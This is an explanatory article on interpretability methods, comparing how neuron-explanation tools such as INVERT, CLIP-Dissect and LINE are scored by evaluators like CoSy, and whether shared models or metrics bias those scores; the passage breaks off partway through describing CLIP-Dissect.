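# Whether evaluations of neuron explanations favour particular explainers or labelling models

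## How neuron explanations are made and scored

A neuron explanation is a short text that describes the inputs to which one part of a neural network responds, such as "dogs" or "grass near animals". Researchers want these explanations because a network can reach the right answer by relying on the wrong cue, and a person can't tell this from the numbers inside it. For example, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports searching for face-sensitive neurons in networks trained on pictures with blurred faces, and repairing an image classifier by deleting neurons that responded to written text in the pictures. Inspecting neurons by hand is laborious, so programs called explainers now write the explanations. Another procedure, the evaluator, scores each explanation, and researchers compare explainers by their average scores.

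Explainers and evaluators often share components, which may favour some explainers over others. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) is an explainer that chooses a word for each neuron using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) is an evaluator that generates pictures from the chosen word and checks whether the neuron responds to them. It uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which reads its prompt through CLIP text encoders. Kopf and colleagues also used CLIP to choose the generator and the wording of the prompt, by measuring how similar the generated pictures were to real photographs.

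Suppose CLIP associates the word "nursery" with pastel colours, and a neuron responds to pastel colours in any room. CLIP-Dissect may then label the neuron "nursery", and the generator may produce pastel nurseries, which will activate the neuron. The label would score well despite being wrong. It is just as possible that CLIP-Dissect scores well because its labels are accurate, and the score alone cannot distinguish between the two cases.

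CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image's list is similar to its own caption's list but not to those of other images' captions. The similarity between two lists then measures how well any text fits any image.

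"Neuron" is used broadly in this field. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that turns a network's input into a single number. Units include single neurons, channels of a convolutional network (averaged over the image), directions in the space of a layer's responses, and features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's responses into simpler components. The paper says an explanation should be a human-readable approximation of this function. An explanation must therefore be right about inputs that don't activate the neuron as well as those that do, but several explainers rely almost entirely on inputs that do.

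### Seven explainers

Explainers for vision networks differ mostly in who or what decides that a picture contains a concept. The oldest, from *Network Dissection* (2017), relies on human labels. The paper merged several image collections into one dataset, Broden, in which most pictures have a label for every pixel. The explainer marks the regions where a neuron's response is in its top 0.5%, compares them with the labelled regions for each concept, and picks the concept with the greatest overlap. It keeps the label only if the overlap score exceeds 0.04. The explainer can only output Broden's classes, which number 1,197 according to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

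INVERT, introduced by Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, also relies on human labelling but needs only one set of labels per picture. It searches for the concept that the neuron detects best, as measured by AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept draws a stronger response than a random picture without it. The candidates are the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and 473 broader categories above them, which INVERT can join with AND, OR and NOT. Bykov and colleagues consider it an advantage that INVERT uses no labelling model, since such a model would be one more black box.

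MILAN, the explainer from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, uses a captioning model and a small language model trained on human descriptions of neurons, rather than looking up human labels. For each of about 20,000 neurons, three crowdworkers described what the image regions that activated it most strongly had in common. To explain a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most strongly and searches for a description that is likely given the strongest regions in those images but not for neurons in general, which keeps it from always producing generic descriptions such as "objects".

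CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose a word that describes a neuron. It needs a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. It computes the CLIP similarity of every picture to every word, then runs the pictures through the network under study and records the neuron's response to each. It picks the word whose similarities to the pictures best match the neuron's responses. Oikarinen and Weng tried four ways of measuring the match and found that the choice mattered a great deal. The best was SoftWPMI, which is related to MILAN's rule. It raises a word's score for fitting the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly and lowers it for fitting pictures in general.

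FALCON also uses CLIP. According to Kopf and colleagues, it takes the pictures that produce the strongest responses, crops them to the part that seems to drive the response, and retrieves the closest captions from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. It then removes concepts that also appear in pictures with weak responses.

The two newest explainers test candidate explanations on generated images before choosing one. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) present one of these explainers, Describe-and-Dissect, in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. The captioning model BLIP describes the images that activate the neuron most, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises the captions into five candidate explanations, and Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each candidate. The method selects the candidate whose generated images rank highest by the neuron's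 response multiplied by their CLIP similarity to the real images that activate it most. Bai and colleagues note that this last stage could also be added to Network Dissection, MILAN or CLIP-Dissect.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeats the guess-and-test cycle. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, the five that score highest for the neuron and five chosen at random. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the names and their scores and proposes a new concept. The image generator SDXL then makes five pictures of that concept, and the neuron's mean response to them is the concept's score. This runs for ten rounds, followed by a summary step. For one neuron in a scene-recognition network, the best starting concept was "pool table" at 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which won with a score of 1.46.

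| Explainer | What it maximises | Models it depends on | Where its words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Overlap of response regions with labelled regions | None (human pixel labels) | Broden's 1,197 classes |
| MILAN | Weighted mutual information between text and strongest regions | Captioner and language model trained on human descriptions | Free text, learned from those descriptions |
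| CLIP-Dissect | SoftWPMI | CLIP | A word list, usually 20,000 common English words |
| FALCON | Average CLIP similarity | CLIP | LAION-400M captions |
| INVERT | AUC | None (human image labels) | Dataset labels and broader categories |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Rank of responses to artificial pictures, times CLIP similarity | BLIP, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Stable Diffusion, CLIP | Free text from GPT-3.5 Turbo |
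| LINE | Mean response to artificial pictures | Llama 3.1 8B, SDXL | ImageNet class names, then Llama's proposals |

Two entries in the table are easy to get wrong. The first is the list of models that Describe-and-Dissect depends on. A similar comparison by Zaigrajew and colleagues lists a captioner, a language model and an image generator, but omits the CLIP model in the method's scoring rule, so anyone using such lists to find shared parts would miss it. The second is LINE's vocabulary. LINE can in principle output any phrase, but Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the language model supplied the winning label for only 25% of neurons on average. For the rest, the label was an ImageNet class name from the starting list, so in practice LINE's vocabulary overlaps heavily with INVERT's.

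### What an evaluator consists of

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all methods for evaluating neuron explanations have the same structure, which they call NeuronEval. They fitted evaluations from 19 studies into it. The methods look even more varied than those for producing explanations. Some show pictures to crowdworkers, others use labelled datasets, and for language models a common approach is to have a second model predict the neuron's responses from the explanation.

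The structure rests on two lists of numbers. Let the test inputs be x₁ to xₙ. The activation vector *a* holds the neuron's response to each input. The concept vector *c* holds, for each input, whether or how strongly the explained concept is present. An evaluator then computes

score = M(*a*, *c*),

where M is the metric, a formula for how well the two lists agree. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy case with six pictures: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. A neuron that responds only to pets has the activation vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The explanation "dog" has the concept vector (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), "pet" has (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" has six ones. "Pet" agrees perfectly. How much "dog" and "animal" lose depends on M.

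A full description of an evaluator includes its metric, the source of its concept vector, its granularity and its probing dataset. An explainer can share any of these with the evaluator.

The metric is the plainest case: INVERT searches for the label with the highest AUC, and AUC is also one of CoSy's two scores.

The concept vector can come from human raters, dataset labels, a labelling model, or a generator whose prompt serves as the label. Explainers use much the same sources. An evaluator that uses CLIP to decide which pictures contain a concept will tend to repeat any mistakes CLIP made when CLIP-Dissect used it for the same task.

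Granularity is the size of the piece of input that gets its own number, which can be a whole picture, a pixel or, in text, a word fragment. CoSy averages a neuron's response over the whole picture. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect do the same by default when they write their explanations. Network Dissection and MILAN work from the regions where the response is strong, and an evaluation that uses only averages gives them no credit for finding the right region.

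The last component is the probing dataset, the inputs on which the evaluator records responses. Oikarinen and colleagues advise that it should not overlap with the data the explainer used, just as an exam should not consist of the homework problems. Kopf and colleagues followed this rule in their own comparison, using training pictures for the explainers and validation pictures for the evaluator. LINE does not fully fit the rule because it draws its first candidates by scoring class names on the ImageNet validation pictures, which are also CoSy's control pictures for networks that classify ImageNet.

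### How CoSy scores an explanation

Vision explainers are often hard to compare because no dataset has labels for every phrase an explainer might produce, such as "table-based exercise". CoSy (Concept Synthesis) avoids this problem by generating images to match each phrase, in three steps.

1. An image generator receives the explanation inside a fixed prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the concept, and produces a set of pictures. Kopf and colleagues used SDXL and 50 pictures per explanation.
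2. The network under study processes these pictures and a control set of real photographs, normally the validation set that belongs to its training data. CoSy records the neuron's response to each picture.
3. CoSy compares the two groups of responses. One score is AUC, here the probability that an artificial picture draws a stronger response than a control picture; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other is the mean activation difference, the gap between the two averages in units of the control group's standard deviation.

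Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output neurons, whose correct explanations are known because each neuron represents one class. Across four networks, the true class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a random class name had an average between 0.44 and 0.49. CoSy can therefore be used to distinguish correct explanations from random ones. This is easier than ranking explainers whose outputs are mostly plausible, which is what CoSy is usually used for.

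In NeuronEval's terms, CoSy sets the concept vector to one for every artificial picture and zero for every control picture, without checking whether the control pictures show the concept. This hardly matters for a narrow concept, since a single ImageNet class accounts for 50 of the 50,000 validation pictures, and Kopf and colleagues obtained nearly the same results on output neurons when they left the class out. But it can greatly lower the score of a correct explanation when the concept is broad. If a neuron responds equally to all animals and two fifths of the control pictures show animals, the artificial pictures for the correct explanation, "animal", win every comparison with the other three fifths and half of the comparisons with the animals. The AUC is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, well below the score of a neuron with an equally correct but narrow explanation. Zaigrajew and colleagues also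 suspect that CoSy may favour more specific concepts.

### Method bias and the swap test

Method bias is a gain or loss in an explainer's score that does not come from the accuracy of its explanations. The animal example is a case of it, if one explainer tends to offer broad words and its rival narrow ones. Shared parts are another possible cause. It helps to write the average score of explainer *m* under evaluator *e* as a sum:

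score(*m*, *e*) = accuracy(*m*) + bias(*m*, *e*) + noise.

This is a simplification (real scores need not add up so neatly) but it keeps three things apart that are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is a property of the explainer alone. A component shared with the evaluation can make an explainer more accurate, in which case it deserves its higher score. Bai and colleagues had a good reason to test candidate labels on generated images, because a concept in real photographs may only accompany what the neuron detects, and new images can separate the two. If that stage removes wrong labels, Describe-and-Dissect will score higher on CoSy because it is more accurate. The use of a generator in both procedures therefore doesn't prove bias.

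Noise is the scatter that comes from testing a limited number of neurons and pictures, and it shrinks as the sample grows. In Kopf and colleagues' results for the network ResNet18, CLIP-Dissect's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.11 across 50 neurons, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.016. With 200 neurons the standard error would fall to about 0.008, but a bias of 0.05 would not change. Large samples therefore don't protect against method bias, and their small error bars can make a biased ranking look more trustworthy than it is.

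Researchers cannot observe accuracy directly for neurons in the middle of a network, because there is no correct answer to compare an explanation with. But they can hold accuracy constant with a swap test. They score a fixed set of explanations from two explainers, replace only the part of the evaluator that one explainer shares, and score the same explanations again. If that explainer's lead shrinks by more than noise can account for, the first evaluator favoured it relative to the second evaluator. If both scores drop equally, the new evaluator is stricter. When the shared part is the metric itself, only a change in ranking is informative, because an AUC of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.05 lie on different scales.

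Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether LINE benefits from using the same image generator as CoSy. They replaced SDXL with FLUX.1 in LINE but not in CoSy. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, while the best competitor scored 0.84, so the shared generator accounts for perhaps 0.02 of LINE's original 0.11 lead. They also scored both variants with an evaluator that doesn't generate images. It uses SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, to predict the neuron's responses to real photographs, then correlates the predictions with the actual responses. The average correlation was 0.047 with SDXL and 0.046 with FLUX.1. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the choice of generator matters only when the evaluator uses a matching one.

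The estimate is useful but confounded, because swapping a component inside the explainer changes the explanations, so their accuracy is no longer held fixed. The second evaluator is needed to check that the new explanations are as good as the old ones, but it provides only weak evidence, since its scores correlate only weakly with CoSy's in Zaigrajew and colleagues' own analysis. Keeping LINE's explanations and regenerating CoSy's images with FLUX.1 would avoid the problem.

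A swap test also needs a replacement model that does not share a lineage with the original. Two models share a lineage if they have weights, training data or a component in common, which is often hard to tell from their names. For example, OpenCLIP was trained separately from OpenAI's CLIP, but the two are still related. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, the dataset behind OpenCLIP, so OpenCLIP was never trained on pairs that CLIP scored as poor matches. If an explainer still leads after OpenCLIP replaces CLIP, the explainer may be accurate, or the two models may have the same blind spots.

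## When an explainer optimises the score that judges it

Most explainers try many candidate labels for a neuron and keep the one that scores highest on some metric. When an evaluator uses the same metric, that explainer has an advantage over explainers that optimised something else. In the extreme case, an evaluator would use INVERT's own pictures, image labels and metric, AUC. INVERT has already found the label with the highest AUC in its vocabulary, so another explainer choosing from the same vocabulary could at best tie with it, even if AUC were a poor measure of accuracy.

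Real evaluators usually share less than this, and testing on new pictures removes part of the advantage. INVERT tries more than a thousand labels per neuron, so some of the winning label's score comes from luck with the particular pictures, which doesn't carry over to new ones. But a metric can also give systematically higher scores to certain kinds of label, such as narrow ones, and new pictures don't correct for that. A shared metric is therefore misleading only to the extent that it rewards something other than accuracy.

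Papers commonly evaluate an explainer with the same score it optimises. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the CLIP-Dissect paper used versions of one formula, weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), both to write explanations and to evaluate them. Network Dissection uses its overlap score for both purposes. The best-documented cases are INVERT and LINE, because CoSy has tested both against explainers that optimise other objectives.

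### Six metrics and a confusing name

Three of the metrics need yes-or-no answers. Count the neuron as active on an input if its response is among the strongest, for example in the top 5%, and count the label as covering an input if the concept is present there. Let A be the set of inputs on which the neuron is active and C the set that the label covers, and write |A| for the number of inputs in A. Then:

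- recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|, the share of the neuron's active inputs that the label covers;
- precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the label's inputs on which the neuron is active;
- IoU (intersection over union) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|, the overlap divided by everything in either set. This is Network Dissection's overlap score.

The other three use the strength of the response. As before, *a* is the activation vector and *c* the concept vector.

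- AUC = P(aᵢ > aⱼ) + ½ P(aᵢ = aⱼ), where i is a random input that the label covers and j a random input that it doesn't cover.
- Mean activation difference (MAD) = the mean of *a* over covered inputs, minus the mean of *a* over all other inputs.
- Pearson correlation = mean[(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄)] / (σₐσ꜀), where ā and c̄ are the means of the two vectors and σₐ and σ꜀ their standard deviations. It is 1 when the two vectors rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

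CoSy defines MAD and AUC slightly differently. Kopf and colleagues divide MAD by the standard deviation of the control responses, and their AUC formula gives no credit for ties. Ties are rare when responses can take any value, so the difference in AUC seldom matters.

"AUC" refers to two different metrics. INVERT and CoSy use it for the formula above, which Oikarinen and colleagues call "Inverse AUC". They reserve "AUC" for P(cᵢ > cⱼ) + ½ P(cᵢ = cⱼ), where i is a random input on which the neuron is active and j a random input on which it is not. CoSy's version measures how well the neuron detects the concept, while the other measures how well the explanation predicts which inputs activate the neuron. The two have opposite weaknesses, so anyone who looks up CoSy's metric under "AUC" in NeuronEval's results will draw the wrong conclusion about it.

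### INVERT against CLIP-Dissect

CoSy's first comparison, from 2024, tested INVERT, which maximises AUC, against CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, which don't. Kopf and colleagues ran all three on 50 randomly chosen neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks, and restricted INVERT to single labels without AND, OR or NOT. MILAN's average AUC never exceeded 0.65. The table gives the averages for INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, with standard deviations across neurons.

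| Network (training data) | AUC, INVERT | AUC, CLIP-Dissect | MAD, INVERT | MAD, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 3.23 ± 1.72 | 3.85 ± 1.88 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.96 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 4.62 ± 2.26 | 4.98 ± 2.57 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 1.67 ± 0.82 | 1.29 ± 1.01 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.73 ± 0.27 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 2.70 ± 3.48 | 4.59 ± 2.62 |
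| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.85 ± 0.16 | 0.82 ± 0.21 | 2.21 ± 1.95 | 2.52 ± 2.33 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | 3.54 ± 1.99 | 3.73 ± 2.39 |

INVERT matches or outperforms CLIP-Dissect on AUC in five of the six networks, but CLIP-Dissect does better on MAD in five of the six. Kopf and colleagues say that AUC may favour INVERT because INVERT optimises AUC when generating explanations.

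Most of these gaps are too small to interpret individually. Treating the two explainers' scores as independent gives INVERT's lead of 0.02 on the Places365 ResNet50 a standard error of about 0.02, and its lead of 0.03 on DenseNet161 a standard error of about 0.04. Both explainers presumably labelled the same neurons, so comparing their scores neuron by neuron could be more precise, but that requires more than averages and standard deviations.

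Only the two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINO, show clear gaps on AUC. INVERT leads by three standard errors on ViT-B/16, and CLIP-Dissect leads by more than five on DINO. In both cases the same explainer also wins on MAD. The DINO result shows that optimising AUC on labelled photographs doesn't guarantee a high AUC on generated pictures.

The choice of metric matters only in the four convolutional networks, where CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD and INVERT ties or leads on AUC. A bias towards INVERT would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. If either direction were equally likely in each network, all four would shift towards INVERT by chance one time in sixteen, and none of the eight gaps reaches two standard errors.

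MAD isn't neutral either. Once a generated picture draws a stronger response than every control picture, an even stronger response adds nothing to AUC but still raises MAD. CLIP-Dissect chooses words that fit the pictures with the strongest responses, so pictures generated from its labels may draw unusually strong responses, which would raise its MAD score. The disagreement could come from AUC favouring INVERT, from MAD favouring CLIP-Dissect, or from both.

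The size of the bias is also hard to estimate. INVERT's AUC leads on the convolutional networks are between 0 and 0.03, so a small bias would be enough to explain them, and a larger one could hide that INVERT does worse than the methods it is compared with.

### LINE and the mean response

LINE, from 2026, sits much closer to its evaluator than INVERT does. Its guess-and-test cycle keeps a scoreboard of every concept tried for a neuron. Llama reads the scoreboard before each new proposal and has instructions not to repeat its earlier ones. Each concept's score is

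s = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5,

which is the neuron's mean response to the five generated pictures of that concept. The closing summary step proposes a concept that sums up the best three, but LINE returns whichever concept on the scoreboard has the highest score.

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the mean response over AUC because AUC requires control pictures and often reaches its maximum, where it can't distinguish a good label from a better one. They say they designed this objective to align with CoSy.

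LINE's target aligns almost exactly with CoSy's MAD, which equals (s − m) / d, where s is the mean response to the generated pictures, and m and d are the mean and standard deviation of the control responses. For any one neuron, m and d are the same whatever the label, so the label with the highest mean response also has the highest MAD. The remaining differences are the wording of the prompt and the number of pictures. A comparison table by Zaigrajew and colleagues lists LINE's target as "avg. activation", so a reader who checks only for matching names would not notice that LINE and CoSy share a metric.

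This objective led LINE to label one neuron "weightlifting", the concept that drew the strongest responses. Llama then proposed related concepts that scored much lower, such as "iron" (0.23), "heavy bar" (0.18) and "weight bar" (0.64). The closing summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66, but Zaigrajew and colleagues think it captures the broader concept that the neuron has learned. They also acknowledge that the search followed the highest-scoring path and neglected other features to which the neuron might respond. The final label omits "pool table", the best starting concept.

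#### Does the loop improve the labels or the score?

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested a version of LINE called Vocab Only, which takes the best concept from the starting scoreboard and skips the rounds of proposals. They scored both versions with CoSy and with the SigLIP correlation evaluator, which can help show whether the gains from those rounds extend beyond the metric that LINE optimises. The table gives averages over 100 neurons per network. The paper prints the correlations in units of 0.1, so 0.047 appears there as 0.47.

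| Network (training data) | AUC, LINE | AUC, Vocab Only | Correlation, LINE | Correlation, Vocab Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| ResNet18 (Places365) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| DINOv3 (LVD-1689M) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
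| Overall | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The loop raises AUC in every network, and it raises overall MAD from 3.01 to 3.71. Vocab Only has the higher correlation in three of the six networks. Over all 600 neurons, the AUC gain of 0.05 is more than seven times its standard error, but the correlation gain of 0.002 is smaller than its standard error.

The loop changes the label of only about a quarter of the neurons, so the averages understate the contrast. If the other neurons kept their labels, as LINE's procedure implies, the new labels gained about 0.2 in AUC but only about 0.008 in correlation.

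Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Vocab Only's wins to the objective, which follows AUC and MAD but is only weakly related to correlation. They suggest that an objective closer to the metrics Oikarinen and colleagues recommend might work better in practice.

The SigLIP evaluator can register a change in labels, even though its average correlations are very low (near 0.05) and it may be poor at recognising unusual concepts. In another experiment, Zaigrajew and colleagues joined the three best concepts on LINE's scoreboard into one label with the word "AND". Overall correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, with gains in all six networks, while AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. The loop has the opposite effect, raising AUC a great deal and correlation hardly at all. Joining concepts plausibly raises correlation because three concepts together account for more of the inputs to which a neuron responds,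 which mostly doesn't affect AUC.

This looks at least partly like fitting to the metric, but that doesn't mean the loop makes labels worse, since overall correlation is no lower with it. The loop may also have improved labels for the two networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. It raised correlation by 0.010 in both, and the two gains together come to about two standard errors. ImageNet's class names are mostly objects, so the starting list probably suits these networks less well and leaves more for Llama to add. This pattern is only visible after the fact, so someone would need to test it on new neurons.

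Two of Zaigrajew and colleagues' checks don't show whether the shared metric favours LINE. Replacing LINE's image generator left its objective unchanged. In their significance tests, LINE was ahead of three rivals in all 18 comparisons on AUC and in 17 of 18 on MAD, but LINE's objective follows those two scores, and a significance test can't detect method bias.

### How a metric can favour narrow or broad labels

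A metric can also favour an explainer that doesn't optimise it. For example, a metric that gives higher scores to narrow labels will favour any explainer that tends to write them.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, five show dogs, five show cats and ten show other animals. A neuron responds with 1 to the dogs and cats and with 0 to everything else. The correct label, "pet", gets a perfect score of 1 on every metric. One explainer writes "dog", which covers five of the ten pictures that activate the neuron. Another writes "animal", which covers all ten and also ten that don't activate it.

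For "dog", recall is 5/10 = 0.5 and precision is 5/5 = 1. For "animal", recall is 10/10 = 1 and precision is 10/20 = 0.5. IoU is 5/10 for "dog" and 10/20 for "animal", so both score 0.5.

MAD is the neuron's mean response to pictures that fit the label minus its mean response to the rest. CoSy also divides this difference by the standard deviation, but this example leaves that step out. The neuron's mean response to dogs is 1. Its mean response to the other 995 pictures is 5/995, or about 0.005, because five of them are cats, so "dog" scores about 0.995. The neuron's mean response to animals is 0.5, because half of them are pets, and its mean response to everything else is 0, so "animal" scores 0.5.

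CoSy's AUC, which is NeuronEval's Inverse AUC, compares each covered picture with each uncovered one and gives the share of pairs in which the covered picture has the stronger response, counting a tie as half. For "dog", every dog ranks above the 990 pictures with no response and ties with the five cats, so the score is (990 + 2.5) / 995 = 0.9975. For "animal", the ten pets rank above all 980 uncovered pictures and the ten other animals tie with all of them, so the score is (10 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.75.

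| Metric | "dog" (too narrow) | "pet" (correct) | "animal" (too broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MAD, not normalised | 0.995 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Inverse AUC (CoSy's AUC) | 0.9975 | 1 | 0.75 |
| AUC in NeuronEval's sense | 0.75 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.705 | 1 | 0.704 |

The label "dog" misses half of what the neuron detects, and "animal" is wrong for half of what it covers. IoU and correlation penalise the two errors about equally. CoSy's AUC penalises the second a hundred times as much as the first (0.25 against 0.0025), while NeuronEval's AUC penalises the first more.

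If one explainer always made the first kind of error and its rival always made the second, the first would score about 0.25 higher on CoSy, a larger gap than any between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect in the 2024 comparison. The first explainer would also score almost as well as one that was always right.

Real explainers do seem to differ in how broad their labels are. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that Describe-and-Dissect often writes very broad labels, such as "various perched creatures", which they attribute to its use of cropped pictures. Kopf and colleagues report that MILAN writes abstract labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and attribute much of its low score to the difficulty of drawing them. Scoring that favours narrow labels may also contribute to both explainers' low scores. But "similar patterns" would be a poor explanation under any metric, so some of the deficit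 is surely deserved. To separate the effect of this bias from that of poor explanations, someone would have to measure how broad each explainer's labels are and compare explainers at equal breadth.

### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests on this reasoning and applied them to 18 metrics. Both tests start with a neuron's correct concept vector and corrupt it.

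The Missing Labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted only drops of more than 0.001. They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, covering vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in every test.

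The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons.

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Favours narrow labels |
| Inverse AUC (CoSy's AUC) | 52.8% | 100.0% | Favours narrow labels |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Favours narrow labels |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Favours broad labels |
| AUC in NeuronEval's sense | 95.0% | 59.2% | Favours broad labels |
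| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Favours broad labels |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Inconclusive |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Only the last five of the 18 metrics pass: F1-score, IoU, AUPRC, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. Some of these are closely related. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for "concept present" changes. Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means, so adding a constant to all of a neuron's responses badly distorts the cosine score, even though it doesn't change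 what the neuron detects. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity, and correlation also did best in their separate test on neurons with known concepts.

Both of CoSy's scores fail the Missing Labels test. CoSy's AUC penalises a label that misses half of the relevant inputs for only about half of real neurons. Chance would produce a similar rate, because a score that random deletion leaves roughly unchanged on average falls for about half of the neurons and rises for the rest.

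The way an evaluator samples its inputs can also cause a failure. In "top-and-random" correlation, which is common for language models, half of the inputs activate the neuron strongly and half are drawn at random. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails on a top-and-random one. Oversampling the strongest responses makes it behave more like recall, which doesn't penalise a label for also covering inputs that don't activate the neuron.

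Most failures happen because neurons rarely activate and concepts rarely occur. For a neuron that matches a concept perfectly and is active on a fraction γ of inputs, deleting half of the labels lowers Inverse AUC by γ / (4 − 2γ). This is 0.026 if the neuron is active on 10% of inputs, 0.0025 at 1%, and 0.00025 at 0.1%, the share of a single class in ImageNet's validation set. Doubling the labels lowers it by 0.25 at any of these frequencies. Sparse autoencoder features are trained to activate rarely, so a label that is too narrow would hardly affect CoSy's two scores for them.

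A possible objection is that real labels don't go wrong at random. A label that is too narrow leaves out a meaningful group, such as all the cats. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on the output neurons of a ViT-B/16 by replacing the random changes with real subcategories and broader categories from the WordNet dictionary, and they describe the results as essentially identical. That is fair for CoSy's metrics. In the Missing Labels test, Inverse AUC fell for 54% of neurons with the WordNet changes and 52% with the random ones, while MAD fell for 52% and 58%. It is less fair for NeuronEval's AUC, which in the Extra Labels test fell for 52% of neurons with the WordNet changes and 17% with the random ones, though it failed the test both times.

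The tests count how often a score falls but not by how much, which matters for benchmarks. In the pet example, Inverse AUC drops by 0.0025 for "dog", which is above the threshold of 0.001 and would count as a success. But the averages in the 2024 comparison have standard errors of roughly 0.01 to 0.04, so a penalty of that size would be too small to distinguish from noise. Oikarinen and colleagues also stress that passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests but is unreliable in other ways.

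These results help to explain why a shared metric is a bigger problem for INVERT and LINE than for Network Dissection. INVERT maximises Inverse AUC, and LINE maximises a quantity that ranks labels exactly as MAD does. Neither objective does much to favour "pet" over "dog", and CoSy then scores the labels with metrics that have the same weakness. Network Dissection maximises IoU, which penalises both kinds of error, so an inaccurate label is less likely to get a high score when IoU is also used to evaluate it.

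CoSy can't simply switch to IoU or correlation, because it doesn't check which control pictures show the concept. A metric that penalises missing labels would count unlabelled pictures that show the concept as errors in the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues note that metrics such as Inverse AUC and MAD suit generated pictures because missing labels barely affect them. To use a metric that passes both tests, an evaluator needs to know which real pictures contain the concept. For free-text explanations, that usually means labelling the pictures with a model such as CLIP or SigLIP, and the explainers being scored may use the same model or a related one.

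## When image explainers and evaluators share CLIP or an image generator

Evaluators of free-text explanations for vision networks usually depend on CLIP, a similar model, or an image generator that encodes its prompt with CLIP. Explainers use the same kinds of model. CLIP-Dissect and FALCON use CLIP to choose words, while LINE and Describe-and-Dissect test candidate labels on generated images. Whether sharing a model raises an explainer's score depends on how the explainer and evaluator each use it.

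### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a label

CLIP-Dissect works in three steps.

1. CLIP-Dissect computes the similarity P(x, t) of every picture x and every candidate word t, which is the inner product of the lists of numbers that CLIP's two encoders produce for them. The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column for each word.
2. The network under study processes the same pictures, and CLIP-Dissect records the neuron's response to each one, averaged over the picture.
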